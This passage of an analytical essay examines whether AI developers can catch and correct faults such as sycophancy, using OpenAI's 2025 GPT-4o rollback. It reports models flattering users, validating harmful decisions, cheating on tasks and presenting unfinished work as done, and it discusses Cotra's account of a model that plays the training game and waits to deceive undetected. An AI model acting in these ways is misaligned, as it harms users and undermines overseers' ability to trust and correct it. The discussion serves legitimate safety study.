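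The reply's author, who also works on alignment, agreed with much of this. Studying weaker systems is useful, and a long, slow period to study them would be better still. But present work could be relevant and still not be enough. Someone facing a deadly asteroid can learn plenty from earlier spaceflights and still have only one chance to deflect it. The author also pointed out that an AI system too weak to take over the world has little use for plans to do so. The first system with a real chance of taking over might therefore be the first to put much effort into scheming. In that case, earlier systems' failures, which didn't come from scheming, would have taught people about a different problem.

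A commenter under the same post quoted an example from the book that shows how a correction can fall short without any scheming. Companies trained early chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still found that asking in Portuguese helped. The companies had corrected the behaviour they had seen in English, but the correction had not fully carried over to Portuguese.

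Another commenter challenged the idea that noticing a fault is most of what it takes to fix it. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 all cheated egregiously on some tasks. According to the commenter, the companies knew about this before release but couldn't fix it in time, though the problem had since eased. Collier answered that the companies could have solved it but had not made it a priority. She gave a similar explanation for ChatGPT's intense sycophancy, which she saw as a predictable result of the developer's conflicting incentives. Based on past failures, she thought the technical problems gave people little to fear, but that people might "screw things up anyway" through power-seeking or laziness.

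That makes the technical half of the optimists' argument more plausible but weakens the fourth premise, because a rollback doesn't change the company's incentives. Lambert disagrees with her about the incentives. After talking to people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories, he concluded that keeping users engaged "isn't remotely on their radar". But those people may not be the ones who decide what to launch.

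Collier was arguing against stories of sudden takeover, and her argument works best against those. In Christiano's stories, the change is already gradual. The corrupted auditors in his 2021 story are worse versions of the dishonest financial advisers, and people do learn from the advisers' dishonesty. Gradual change gives people many attempts, but they may not be able to tell when an attempt has failed.

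### Christiano's own optimism about experiments

Christiano is more hopeful about this than his stories might suggest. In a written debate in December 2022, he said that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous. They would also be able to measure clearly whether their remedies were working, and he thought the results should carry over to the case that worries him most, an AI coup. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, the kind of pretence Cotra's schemers practise. He gave researchers a better than even chance of being able to study it the same way, if it arises at all.

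He reasoned that most plausible safety methods rest on some claim that researchers can check early. If a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, for example, they can test whether they understand those of today's harmless models. They can also prefer methods that have no particular reason to fail just when AI systems become dangerous. OpenAI could run a modest experiment of this sort on the April update by training one copy of the model with the thumbs signal and one without it, then comparing how much each flatters.

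Christiano's opponent in the debate doubted that good behaviour in the laboratory would continue in the real world, where systems can keep notes, use tools and change how they store what they know. Christiano replied that researchers could study many of those changes in advance. He did name some ways experiments might mislead. A failure in a laboratory is less likely to alarm people than one in the world. And if developers use human raters to train away any tendency to seize control, the training may work up to the level at which humans can judge and then fail.

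Christiano also expected companies to respond to bad results. He guessed that they would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked, while his opponent guessed 1% to 5%. He expected concern to delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but rather subtle, and by one to two years in the middling version of the futures that worried him. So Christiano, who wrote the best-known gradual-failure story, accepts much of what the optimists believe about noticing and correcting problems, but he still thinks this process could fail.

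### Users caught what the tests missed

An obvious objection is that the public caught the flattery after OpenAI's own process had let it through. On this view, the episode is evidence against OpenAI's ability to correct its systems, and the good outcome was luck.

Optimists can reply that the public is part of the process for catching problems. OpenAI takes roughly this position in its longer post. It says that its evaluations will not catch everything and that, for subtle or emerging problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". One of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The company would not have learned this from a fixed set of test questions.

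Having many users also makes faults more likely to be reported. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If only one in a million of them had reported a fault, the company would have received 500 reports a week.

This is a fair reply for a fault like flattery, but it works only under certain conditions. People have to notice the fault and repair it before it does lasting harm:

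*d* + *r* < *T*,

where *d* is the detection delay, *r* the time the repair takes and *T* the time until the harm becomes irreversible. On Lambert's count, *d* and *r* together came to about three and a half days. If the flattery began with the March update, they came to about a month. For most users, who got some silly compliments, either was soon enough. For someone who had stopped taking their medication and heard that ChatGPT was proud of them, a few days could have been too long.

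The reply fails when *T* is very short, as it would be if an AI system carried out a cyberattack within hours. OpenAI accepts this in practice by promising extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knows about, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The reply also fails when the developer cannot withdraw the system, or when the system is used only inside the company, out of public view.

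It also fails when users see the output but can't tell that anything is wrong, because then *d* has no obvious limit. And it may fail when they like the output. In April 2025, the clicks and complaints OpenAI received from the public conflicted. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. They were right this time, but OpenAI had to be willing to believe them over its own figures.

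The optimists' case would be stronger if developers' own tests stopped bad releases, and the best recent evidence that they can comes from September 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

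Even so, OpenAI's mistake in April 2025 was to trust good numbers over a few people's unease, and a company whose tests count against a model doesn't face that choice. A closer test of what OpenAI learned would be a model that scores well and pleases its trial users but makes a few experienced testers uneasy.

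## The pessimists' case that only clumsy flattery gets caught

Before OpenAI released the April update, some of its testers felt the model was slightly off. A model that flattered more skilfully might have pleased them as well as the trial users, so pessimists think the quick correction is weak evidence about the failures they fear.

Pessimists give three reasons, which are often treated as one. The flattery people notice may not be representative of all AI flattery. Correcting the flattery people notice may change the flattery that remains. And an AI system that understands its own training may learn to misbehave only where nobody will catch it. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

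### Noticed flattery is a biased sample

Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, made the point about sampling in the week of the rollback. In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT‑4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Every example in the news had already struck somebody as flattery, so nobody can tell from those examples how many flattering answers users took for honest ones.

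Stewart added that AI was "not yet capable" of skilful, harder-to-detect sycophancy but would be "someday soon". If he was right, there was little skilful flattery to miss in April 2025, and the public caught most of the sycophancy that existed. He was warning about later models, whose flattery people may be much worse at detecting.

Ordinary users may take a while to notice even crude flattery that they could recognise from the output alone. When Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, it called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admits that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. Someone who asked for feedback only once might never have had that doubt.

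Subtle sycophancy is harder for users to notice. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats open agreement with a false claim as the most obvious form of sycophancy. In a subtler form, the model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it. Suppose a shopkeeper asks how to finance a second branch and mentions that the first one loses money only because of the weather. A chatbot that replies with a competent financing plan has told the shopkeeper what they wanted to hear without praising them. The shopkeeper would notice the fault only if they already doubted that the weather was to blame.

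The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026), suspects that skilful sycophancy already exists. He thinks newer models may be getting better at pleasing "smart, neurotic information workers", who dislike open praise, by disagreeing with them without making them feel stupid. If the model raises an objection that users can answer by clarifying their idea, they come away feeling that they welcome rigorous criticism, whereas a devastating objection would spoil the effect.

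Goedecke noticed something like this when he asked models about drafts for his blog. If his argument ran A, B, C, the model would suggest B, A, C. When he made the change and showed the result to a fresh instance of the same model, it would sometimes praise the draft and suggest A, B, C.

This is an anecdote, and it has more ordinary explanations. The two orders may be about equally good, a model asked for suggestions will usually make one, and a fresh instance has no access to the earlier advice. A better test would use a draft with a serious flaw planted in it, which the user would claim as their own half the time and attribute to a stranger the other half. If a model pointed out the flaw in the stranger's draft but offered the supposed author some easy objection instead, Goedecke's suspicion would look much stronger. He mentions in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, his post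 about the April update, that he had already advised users to pretend somebody else wrote their work. He also points out that current benchmarks mostly test for obvious sycophancy, such as reinforcing delusions or reflexively taking the user's side.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a more detailed account of approval-seeking in delegated work. It describes large tasks on which Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and to a lesser extent Opus 4.6, skipped the trickier parts and then presented the job as finished, often with a long list of everything the model had done. The work seemed to be going well until the user later found out that it had gone much worse. Using a second AI instance as a reviewer helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it too, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for.

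The essay is based mostly on one person's use of the models, on unusually hard tasks with little supervision, and its author acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. The author also noticed these failures. Anyone arguing that people miss subtle approval-seeking faces the same problem, because every example they can describe is one that somebody eventually caught. Such examples are better evidence that faults can take a long time to detect than that some will never be found.

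The claim that only clumsy flattery gets caught also obscures the difference between noticing a fault and correcting it. People had been making fun of OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months before the April update, as Goedecke wrote at the time, yet the company withdrew a model only when the flattery became absurd.

### Correction changes what is left

Steven Adler raised the second worry with Goldman at the time of the rollback. He said a developer can tell a model not to be sycophantic but might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious", because it is hard to align a model to the precise values its developer wants. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Goldman also consulted, thought targeted fixes might help a little, but that a full remedy would need bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

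Adler's remark could describe two quite different outcomes. One is filtering, in which correction removes the forms of flattery that people see, so the unseen ones make up a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 approval-seeking answers a day, 80 crude and 20 subtle, and its developer catches and removes 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 crude answers and 18 subtle ones. The subtle share rises from 20% to 69%, but the total falls from 100 to 26, and the number of subtle answers falls from 20 to 18.

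Now suppose that training still rewards approval, and this pressure brings the total back to 100 in the proportions the correction left. The chatbot then gives about 31 crude answers and 69 subtle ones. This is displacement, in which approval-seeking that the developer suppressed in one form returns in another, and the unseen forms increase in absolute number.

| Illustrative case | Crude | Subtle | Total | Subtle share |
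|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Filtering | 8 | 18 | 26 | 69% |
| Displacement | 31 | 69 | 100 | 69% |

Only displacement supports the strong pessimist claim that correcting crude flattery gives people more subtle flattery. If only filtering occurs, pessimists can still say that the remaining cases are harder to find and that the next correction will probably be slower. But a developer who measured only the share of flattery that is subtle would see 69% in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

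Filtering still reduces total harm, because the numbers of crude and subtle answers both fall, as long as each remaining answer does no more harm than it did before. This holds however much worse a subtle answer is than a crude one. Pessimists can challenge the condition, since people may trust a chatbot more once it stops gushing, and that misplaced trust could undo the benefit of a correction even without displacement. If crude and subtle answers were equally harmful before the correction, the 18 remaining subtle ones would have to become about five times as harmful to cancel the gain. If a subtle answer was already ten times as harmful as a crude one, an increase of about half would be enough.

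#### Why suppressed flattery might come back

For displacement to happen, something has to replace the flattery that was removed. The invented scores used earlier for the thumbs signal show how training could produce a replacement without any scheming by the model. With 40% of the weight on the thumbs signal, a flattering answer scored 6.0 and an honest one 5.6. Suppose a third kind of answer, which raises an easy objection and otherwise agrees with the user, gets 5 points from the primary signal and 7.25 from the thumbs signal. Its total is 5.9, which is between the other two.

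At first, training favours open flattery. If the developer takes a point off every gushing answer, flattery drops to 5.0, and the easy objection now beats both it and the honest answer. If the developer instead cuts the weight on thumbs ratings back to 20%, the honest answer scores 5.8, the easy objection 5.45 and flattery 5.0. The penalty discourages one way of winning approval but leaves the reward for approval in place, while the lower weight reduces that reward. OpenAI promised both kinds of step after the rollback. If pessimists are right about displacement, its promise to change how it uses feedback is the more important of the two.

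Even a partial refill can do damage. In the first example, correction removed only two of the 20 subtle answers, so if the new answers were mostly subtle, there would be more than 20 once the total rose from 26 to about 29. If all 74 missing answers came back in the original mix of four crude to one subtle, there would still be about 33 subtle ones. Both results assume that the developer catches few subtle cases and that the correction does not affect the rest.

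Correcting one fault in a model can cause another. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's Joanne Jang said in her Reddit Q&A that early efforts to reduce hallucinations had led to models that hedged compulsively. But compulsive hedging is conspicuous, and OpenAI noticed it, so the case gives no reason to think new faults will usually be harder to see than old ones.

There is also some doubt about where the pressure comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in open models at successive stages of training. The models acquired much of it during pre-training, when they learn to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers. Later training on people's preferences often added little or nothing on most benchmarks. The researchers also identified patterns inside the models that were associated with sycophancy and used them to rate the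 training datasets. For every model, the four datasets rated most sycophantic were all used for supervised fine-tuning.

If a model flatters mainly because it imitated flattering examples, approval ratings are less likely to bring the flattery back after a developer removes some of it. That weakens the proposed mechanism for displacement. It also weakens the optimists' hope for an easy repair, since changing preference training alone would leave the main source in place. The finding may not apply to the April update, though, because OpenAI suspects that the thumbs signal increased that update's flattery.

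#### Whether a correction spreads to unseen forms

Optimists have a better reply than pointing to the falling total. A model trained to avoid crude flattery may learn a general habit, such as giving the same assessment whoever is asking, and so flatter less in ways that nobody penalised. Suppose the correction in the first example also halves the 18 subtle answers that escaped notice, leaving 8 crude and 9 subtle. The subtle share has still risen, to 53%, but there are fewer than half as many subtle answers as at the start. Correction would then be working better than the developer could see.

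*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives a reason not to count on this. It argues that models agree with users for qualitatively different reasons, and that the resulting forms of sycophancy may not respond to the same fix or carry over to new situations in the same way. Two models could have the same overall score while one seeks social approval and the other avoids conflict. A developer who relies on a single score may therefore overestimate what a fix achieved. The paper argues for measuring the forms separately but leaves open how often a fix for one helps with another. Experiments can test that directly by training models against one kind of approval-seeking and then looking for others.

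Redwood Research expects the outcome to differ from task to task. Its essay gives about a 70% chance that the problems it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least stop being among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone. It thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree, and it expects, with less confidence, subtler versions even on some tasks that are not especially hard to check. This is mostly a prediction of filtering, in which companies fix the faults customers notice and the ones customers can't check remain. The forecast doesn't depend on hidden faults becoming more common as visible ones are fixed, and it allows for a large fall in the total.

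### A system that understands its training

The third argument, unlike filtering and displacement, requires a model to know that it is in training. Cotra worked it out most fully in her 2022 essay. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a very capable model, Alex, on human feedback. Alex knows that it is a machine-learning model, how people rate its work, and what they tend to overlook. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful models it can and takes only obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She makes both assumptions to see what would follow, without claiming that either is true.

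Human raters make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes get more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Cotra expects it to learn what she calls "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly disregarding what Magma wants whenever that gets it more reward.

Cotra then asks what happens if Magma catches Alex doing something egregious, such as bypassing the company's security. The simplest response is to give that behaviour a large negative reward, find and penalise similar acts in the records, and build artificial situations that tempt Alex to do it again. She expects this to "dramatically" reduce the bad behaviour that Magma can detect. But Alex would then score best by avoiding any bad act that people could plausibly punish later, so she concludes that the penalties would "likely select for patience". Alex would wait for an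 opportunity to take control so quickly that nobody could penalise it afterwards. Magma's training would also have removed the behaviour that could have warned it, a danger close to the one in Christiano's 2019 remark about societies that stop every small failure early.

Other precautions have the same weakness in her account. If Magma hires more thoughtful raters or builds tests, Alex gains by finding out what the raters miss and working out when it is being tested. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Magma eliminates every situation in training where Alex could see that deception would earn more reward.

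A small calculation shows what penalties do to a system that reasons this way. Let *g* be what it gains from cheating unnoticed, *L* what it loses when someone catches it, and *p* the chance that someone does. Cheating pays on average when (1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, which is the same as

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the gain from undetected cheating and the loss from being caught are both 1, the system cheats whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. If the developer raises the loss to 9, it cheats only when the chance is below 10%. The heavier penalty prevents a lot of cheating, but auditors will catch fewer than one in ten of the cheats that remain. This is only filtering, but it becomes displacement if the system also gets better at creating opportunities to cheat with a low chance of detection.

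Holden Karnofsky describes the resulting puzzle for researchers in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose they change how they train a model and then find fewer cases of deception. The model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it, so that it now deceives them only when they wouldn't. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation found that he had run a sophisticated doping programme.

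Karnofsky says the last of these possibilities "could be useful" if people set up auditing in many real situations, because a system that expects auditors to catch it most of the time will behave most of the time. The calculation above gives the same result, but it doesn't settle how the system will act once it has enough power that no auditor can stop it.

He also discusses Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found out partly by testing cars on the road, and points out that nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, which would mean giving it a real chance to take over. Flattery is much easier to investigate, because researchers can compare a chatbot's behaviour in ordinary conversations and in a developer's evaluation, and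 nothing terrible happens if it fails. The Armstrong problem is therefore less severe for sycophancy than for the takeover that worries Cotra and Karnofsky, although subtle sycophancy would still be hard to recognise in either setting.

#### Whether any of this applies to present models

GPT‑4o showed no sign of patience, flattering people in public on a scale that soon embarrassed its developer. A model can acquire that habit by imitating flattering examples or by earning clicks, without any awareness that it is in training. On the LessWrong version of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one commenter argued that current AIs do not play the training game, which would mean modelling the training process and choosing actions that will earn reward. Redwood Research attributes the overselling it describes to a mix of habits and drives that scored well in training, and doubts that the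 models have coherent goals of their own or intend any sabotage. But in its later post on fitness-seeking, Redwood Research says this behaviour, though "still somewhat incoherent", increasingly resembles an effort to perform well in training and evaluations.

So the April episode provides almost no direct evidence for or against the third argument. GPT‑4o gave no sign of reasoning about detection, so optimists can't use it to show that developers will catch a system that does. Nor can pessimists treat a good record after the correction as a sign of concealment. Cotra acknowledges that if researchers train out each fault and stop finding new ones, safety training may be working, or the models may have learned to anticipate the tests. She feared that both sides might cite the same evidence for years and draw opposite conclusions.

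She also considers the hope that honesty is a simple or natural strategy, so that training would settle on it even when deception scores a little higher. The arguments she had heard for this did not persuade her. She thinks it risky to bet that training will be strong enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet too weak to push that model from honesty to deception. She thinks more capable models would make the danger worse, because they would be better at applying what they learned about pleasing their raters to new situations.

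#### When developers run out of visible faults

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen makes a related case that doesn't depend on present models scheming. He argues against the hope that developers can start with a roughly corrigible AI system, meaning one that doesn't resist correction, and improve it step by step with the system's help. He expects this process to fix all the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel", because developers learn from faults they can see and none of those will be left.

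Gillen compares the task to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but most of the difficulty lies in the differences between the lake and the ocean. Shipbuilders can deal with those by testing the strength of each part and making conservative guesses about the worst waves. Gillen thinks AI developers lack a comparable understanding of how training shapes behaviour in very different situations. When they notice bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but they don't know whether they have fixed the cause in the AI "or just taught it to pass the tests".

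Developers can test for ordinary flattery in conditions close to those in which people use the model. ChatGPT's users asked for the same kinds of advice before and after the correction, so developers can keep checking how it responds to those requests. Gillen is concerned with a much larger change, in which an AI system has run research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about its goals. A model corrected for flattery has not been tested in anything like those conditions.

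He accepts that each problem developers catch and patch improves the odds somewhat. But he argues that the benefit levels off quickly once the visible problems are gone, so developers have to estimate how much risk will remain at that point before they decide to continue. He considers this path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining design flaws that would pass every available test and cause trouble later, and he acknowledges that anyone looking for such flaws may think up many very implausible ones.

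## Whether the correction held

In April, OpenAI took only days to withdraw one update, but removing ChatGPT's tendency to please people was a separate and larger job. Optimists and pessimists usually both treat the withdrawal as a correction, though they disagree about what it means. The optimists' argument depends on the tendency itself being removed, because a milder form of the fault can go on doing harm after the public stops complaining. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, also wondered what a test for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch. Later events make the answer to his title's question fairly clear for GPT‑4o, but much less clear for the models that replaced it.

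### What OpenAI put back

OpenAI's staff called the restored version GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the updates Altman meant when he said that the last couple had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company told users on 2 May that they now had a version with "more balanced responses". That was presumably true compared with the April update, but some of the flattery remained.

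OpenAI had also received warnings before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Some of the emails may have been about an even earlier version than GG, which came out only at the end of March.

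Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much flattery the rollback removed. No independent test of GPT‑4o before and after the update seems to exist, and outsiders can no longer run one. OpenAI used to let developers use ChatGPT's current version of GPT‑4o through its API, which connects other people's software to a model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI removed that access on 17 February 2026, and that the newest fixed copy it still offers dates from November 2024, months before either GG or the update.

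In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out how little OpenAI had disclosed about its fixes. Eight days later, the company published its first figures in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing. OpenAI notes there that changing a system prompt, as it had done in the spring, has a more limited effect than further training, and the further training it describes was for GPT-5. So as far as OpenAI has disclosed, ChatGPT's default model for the three months after the spring change was an older, somewhat sycophantic one with a better system prompt.

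### Harms people attribute to GPT‑4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The reporters describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so the harmful validation did not end with the rollback.

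These cases don't show how common the problem was, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With that many vulnerable users, reporters could find 50 crises even if the chatbot had caused none of them. The conversations are better evidence than the number of cases, because they show ChatGPT agreeing with people who needed someone to disagree.

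The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. His conversations about suicide began before the April update, so the update cannot have been the whole problem. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

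A later case bears more directly on whether the correction held. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o helped her reduce her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, without medical supervision, advised her not to tell her doctors, and blamed possible signs of seizures on other causes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they also say GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days.

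New York Times reporting supports part of the complaint. Its reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that the chatbot repeatedly supported her decision to come off the drug, although she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered it, given her history. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot's advice caused her death or whether OpenAI is liable. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older model, since discontinued. The company had not yet answered the suit in court when IBTimes UK reported on it.

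Wan's messages about tapering came about nine months after ChatGPT told another user who said they had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. If her parents are right about the model and the New York Times is right about the messages, GPT‑4o was still responding in much the same way to someone for whom this was extremely dangerous.

Other suits may concern later models. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after GPT‑4o left ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The article does not name the model. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced this suit and two others on 16 October.

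Two days earlier, eight American states had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. They claim that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage trust, and that this can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and give harmful medical advice. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs have also brought dozens of suits, and that no court has found the states' allegations to be true. Lawsuits also become public long after the conversations they describe. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, all the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous.

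We therefore can't tell from the suits whether ChatGPT is more or less sycophantic now than a year ago. But people have made serious complaints about its agreeableness long after the rollback, and in Wan's case there is a large written record to check.

### The users who wanted GPT‑4o back

OpenAI released GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model, and had preferred GPT‑4o's "conversational style and warmth".

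The company then tried to limit the risk while keeping the model. In September it began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this publicly on 27 September. Wu describes such changes as a further part of the dispute, since people who had chosen GPT‑4o could end up talking to a different model.

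By mid-October, Altman was ready to give users more of what they had missed. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside the company the same month. He said that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since said that feedback from GPT‑4o's users "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which also came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

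On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT for good, and it did so on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many liked it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. Even 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported in October 2025 would be 800,000 people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026), and some users tried to build their own versions of it.

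In April the loudest users wanted less flattery, but in August the loudest users wanted the more flattering model back, and OpenAI gave in faster than it had in April. This is a problem for the optimists, who count on users to complain when a chatbot flatters them. Complaints push a company towards what the complainers want, which may not be good for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a group of 1,000 users, absurd flattery annoys 300 enough to complain, while 100 would complain if it disappeared. A company that follows complaints would remove it. If milder flattery annoys only 20 users enough to complain, but the same 100 would miss it, the company would leave it alone. This process removes the worst flattery quickly but leaves much of the tendency in place. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI replaced the April update with GG.

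The protests were about more than flattery, though. Wu analysed 61,846 original posts published on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. The posters valued a way of working or talking that they had built up over a long time, and many doubted that the replacement was adequate or thought OpenAI's decisions unreasonable. A language model categorised the posts, which came from people who had joined a campaign, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary subscribers wanted. But warmth differs from sycophancy. A warm friend can still tell someone to keep taking their medication, and a user who found GPT‑5 cold may have had a reasonable complaint about its manner.

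OpenAI also eventually retired the model over the campaigners' objections, so the protest only delayed the correction by about six months. The delay mattered because Wan was planning her taper in January 2026, and if OpenAI had kept to its August decision, she could not have used GPT‑4o in ChatGPT to plan it. Another model might have given her the same advice, but by then OpenAI had spent months training its models to handle such conversations better.

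### What the tests measured

To reduce sycophancy in GPT‑5, OpenAI scored the model's replies in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT and used the sycophancy score as a reward signal. It then compared the new models with GPT‑4o, first on a fixed set of messages and then in early A/B tests with real users.

The most useful independent test is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Princeton University. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT‑4o and GPT‑5. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or home-made scientific theories. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website for half of the conversations, and the rest went through the API. Two research assistants and GPT‑5 each graded every reply.

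Figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's automated audit of its own Claude models, which ran roughly 4,000 test investigations on each model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reproduces the averages from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Who ran the test | Models compared | What counted against a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed messages | GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 | OpenAI's sycophancy score | GPT‑4o 0.145; GPT‑5's fast model 0.052; its reasoning model 0.040 |
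| OpenAI, early A/B tests | GPT‑4o and GPT‑5's fast model | Sycophantic replies in a random sample | 69% fewer for free users and 75% fewer for paying users |
| Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT website | GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 | Overt praise, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice | GPT‑4o about three times as bad as GPT‑5 |
| Anthropic, automated audit | Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Opus 5 1.77; Opus 5.5 1.60 |

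These scales are not comparable, so nobody can use them to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. In each comparison within a row, the newer model did better.

The GPT‑4o in OpenAI's first row was the most recent version, which OpenAI had released or restored after withdrawing the April update. On OpenAI's own scale, this supposedly balanced model was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model that replaced it. OpenAI gave no score for the April update, so it is still unclear whether the rollback removed most of the flattery or only the most conspicuous part.

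These figures warrant caution mainly because OpenAI had trained GPT‑5 on a sycophancy score. If the company used the same method to grade the tests, GPT‑5 may have done well partly because it had learned to avoid responses that the method scored poorly. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April, when it counted thumbs-up clicks in both training and testing. The A/B tests are somewhat more reassuring because they used real conversations, but OpenAI called those results preliminary and has not published the conversations or the grading.

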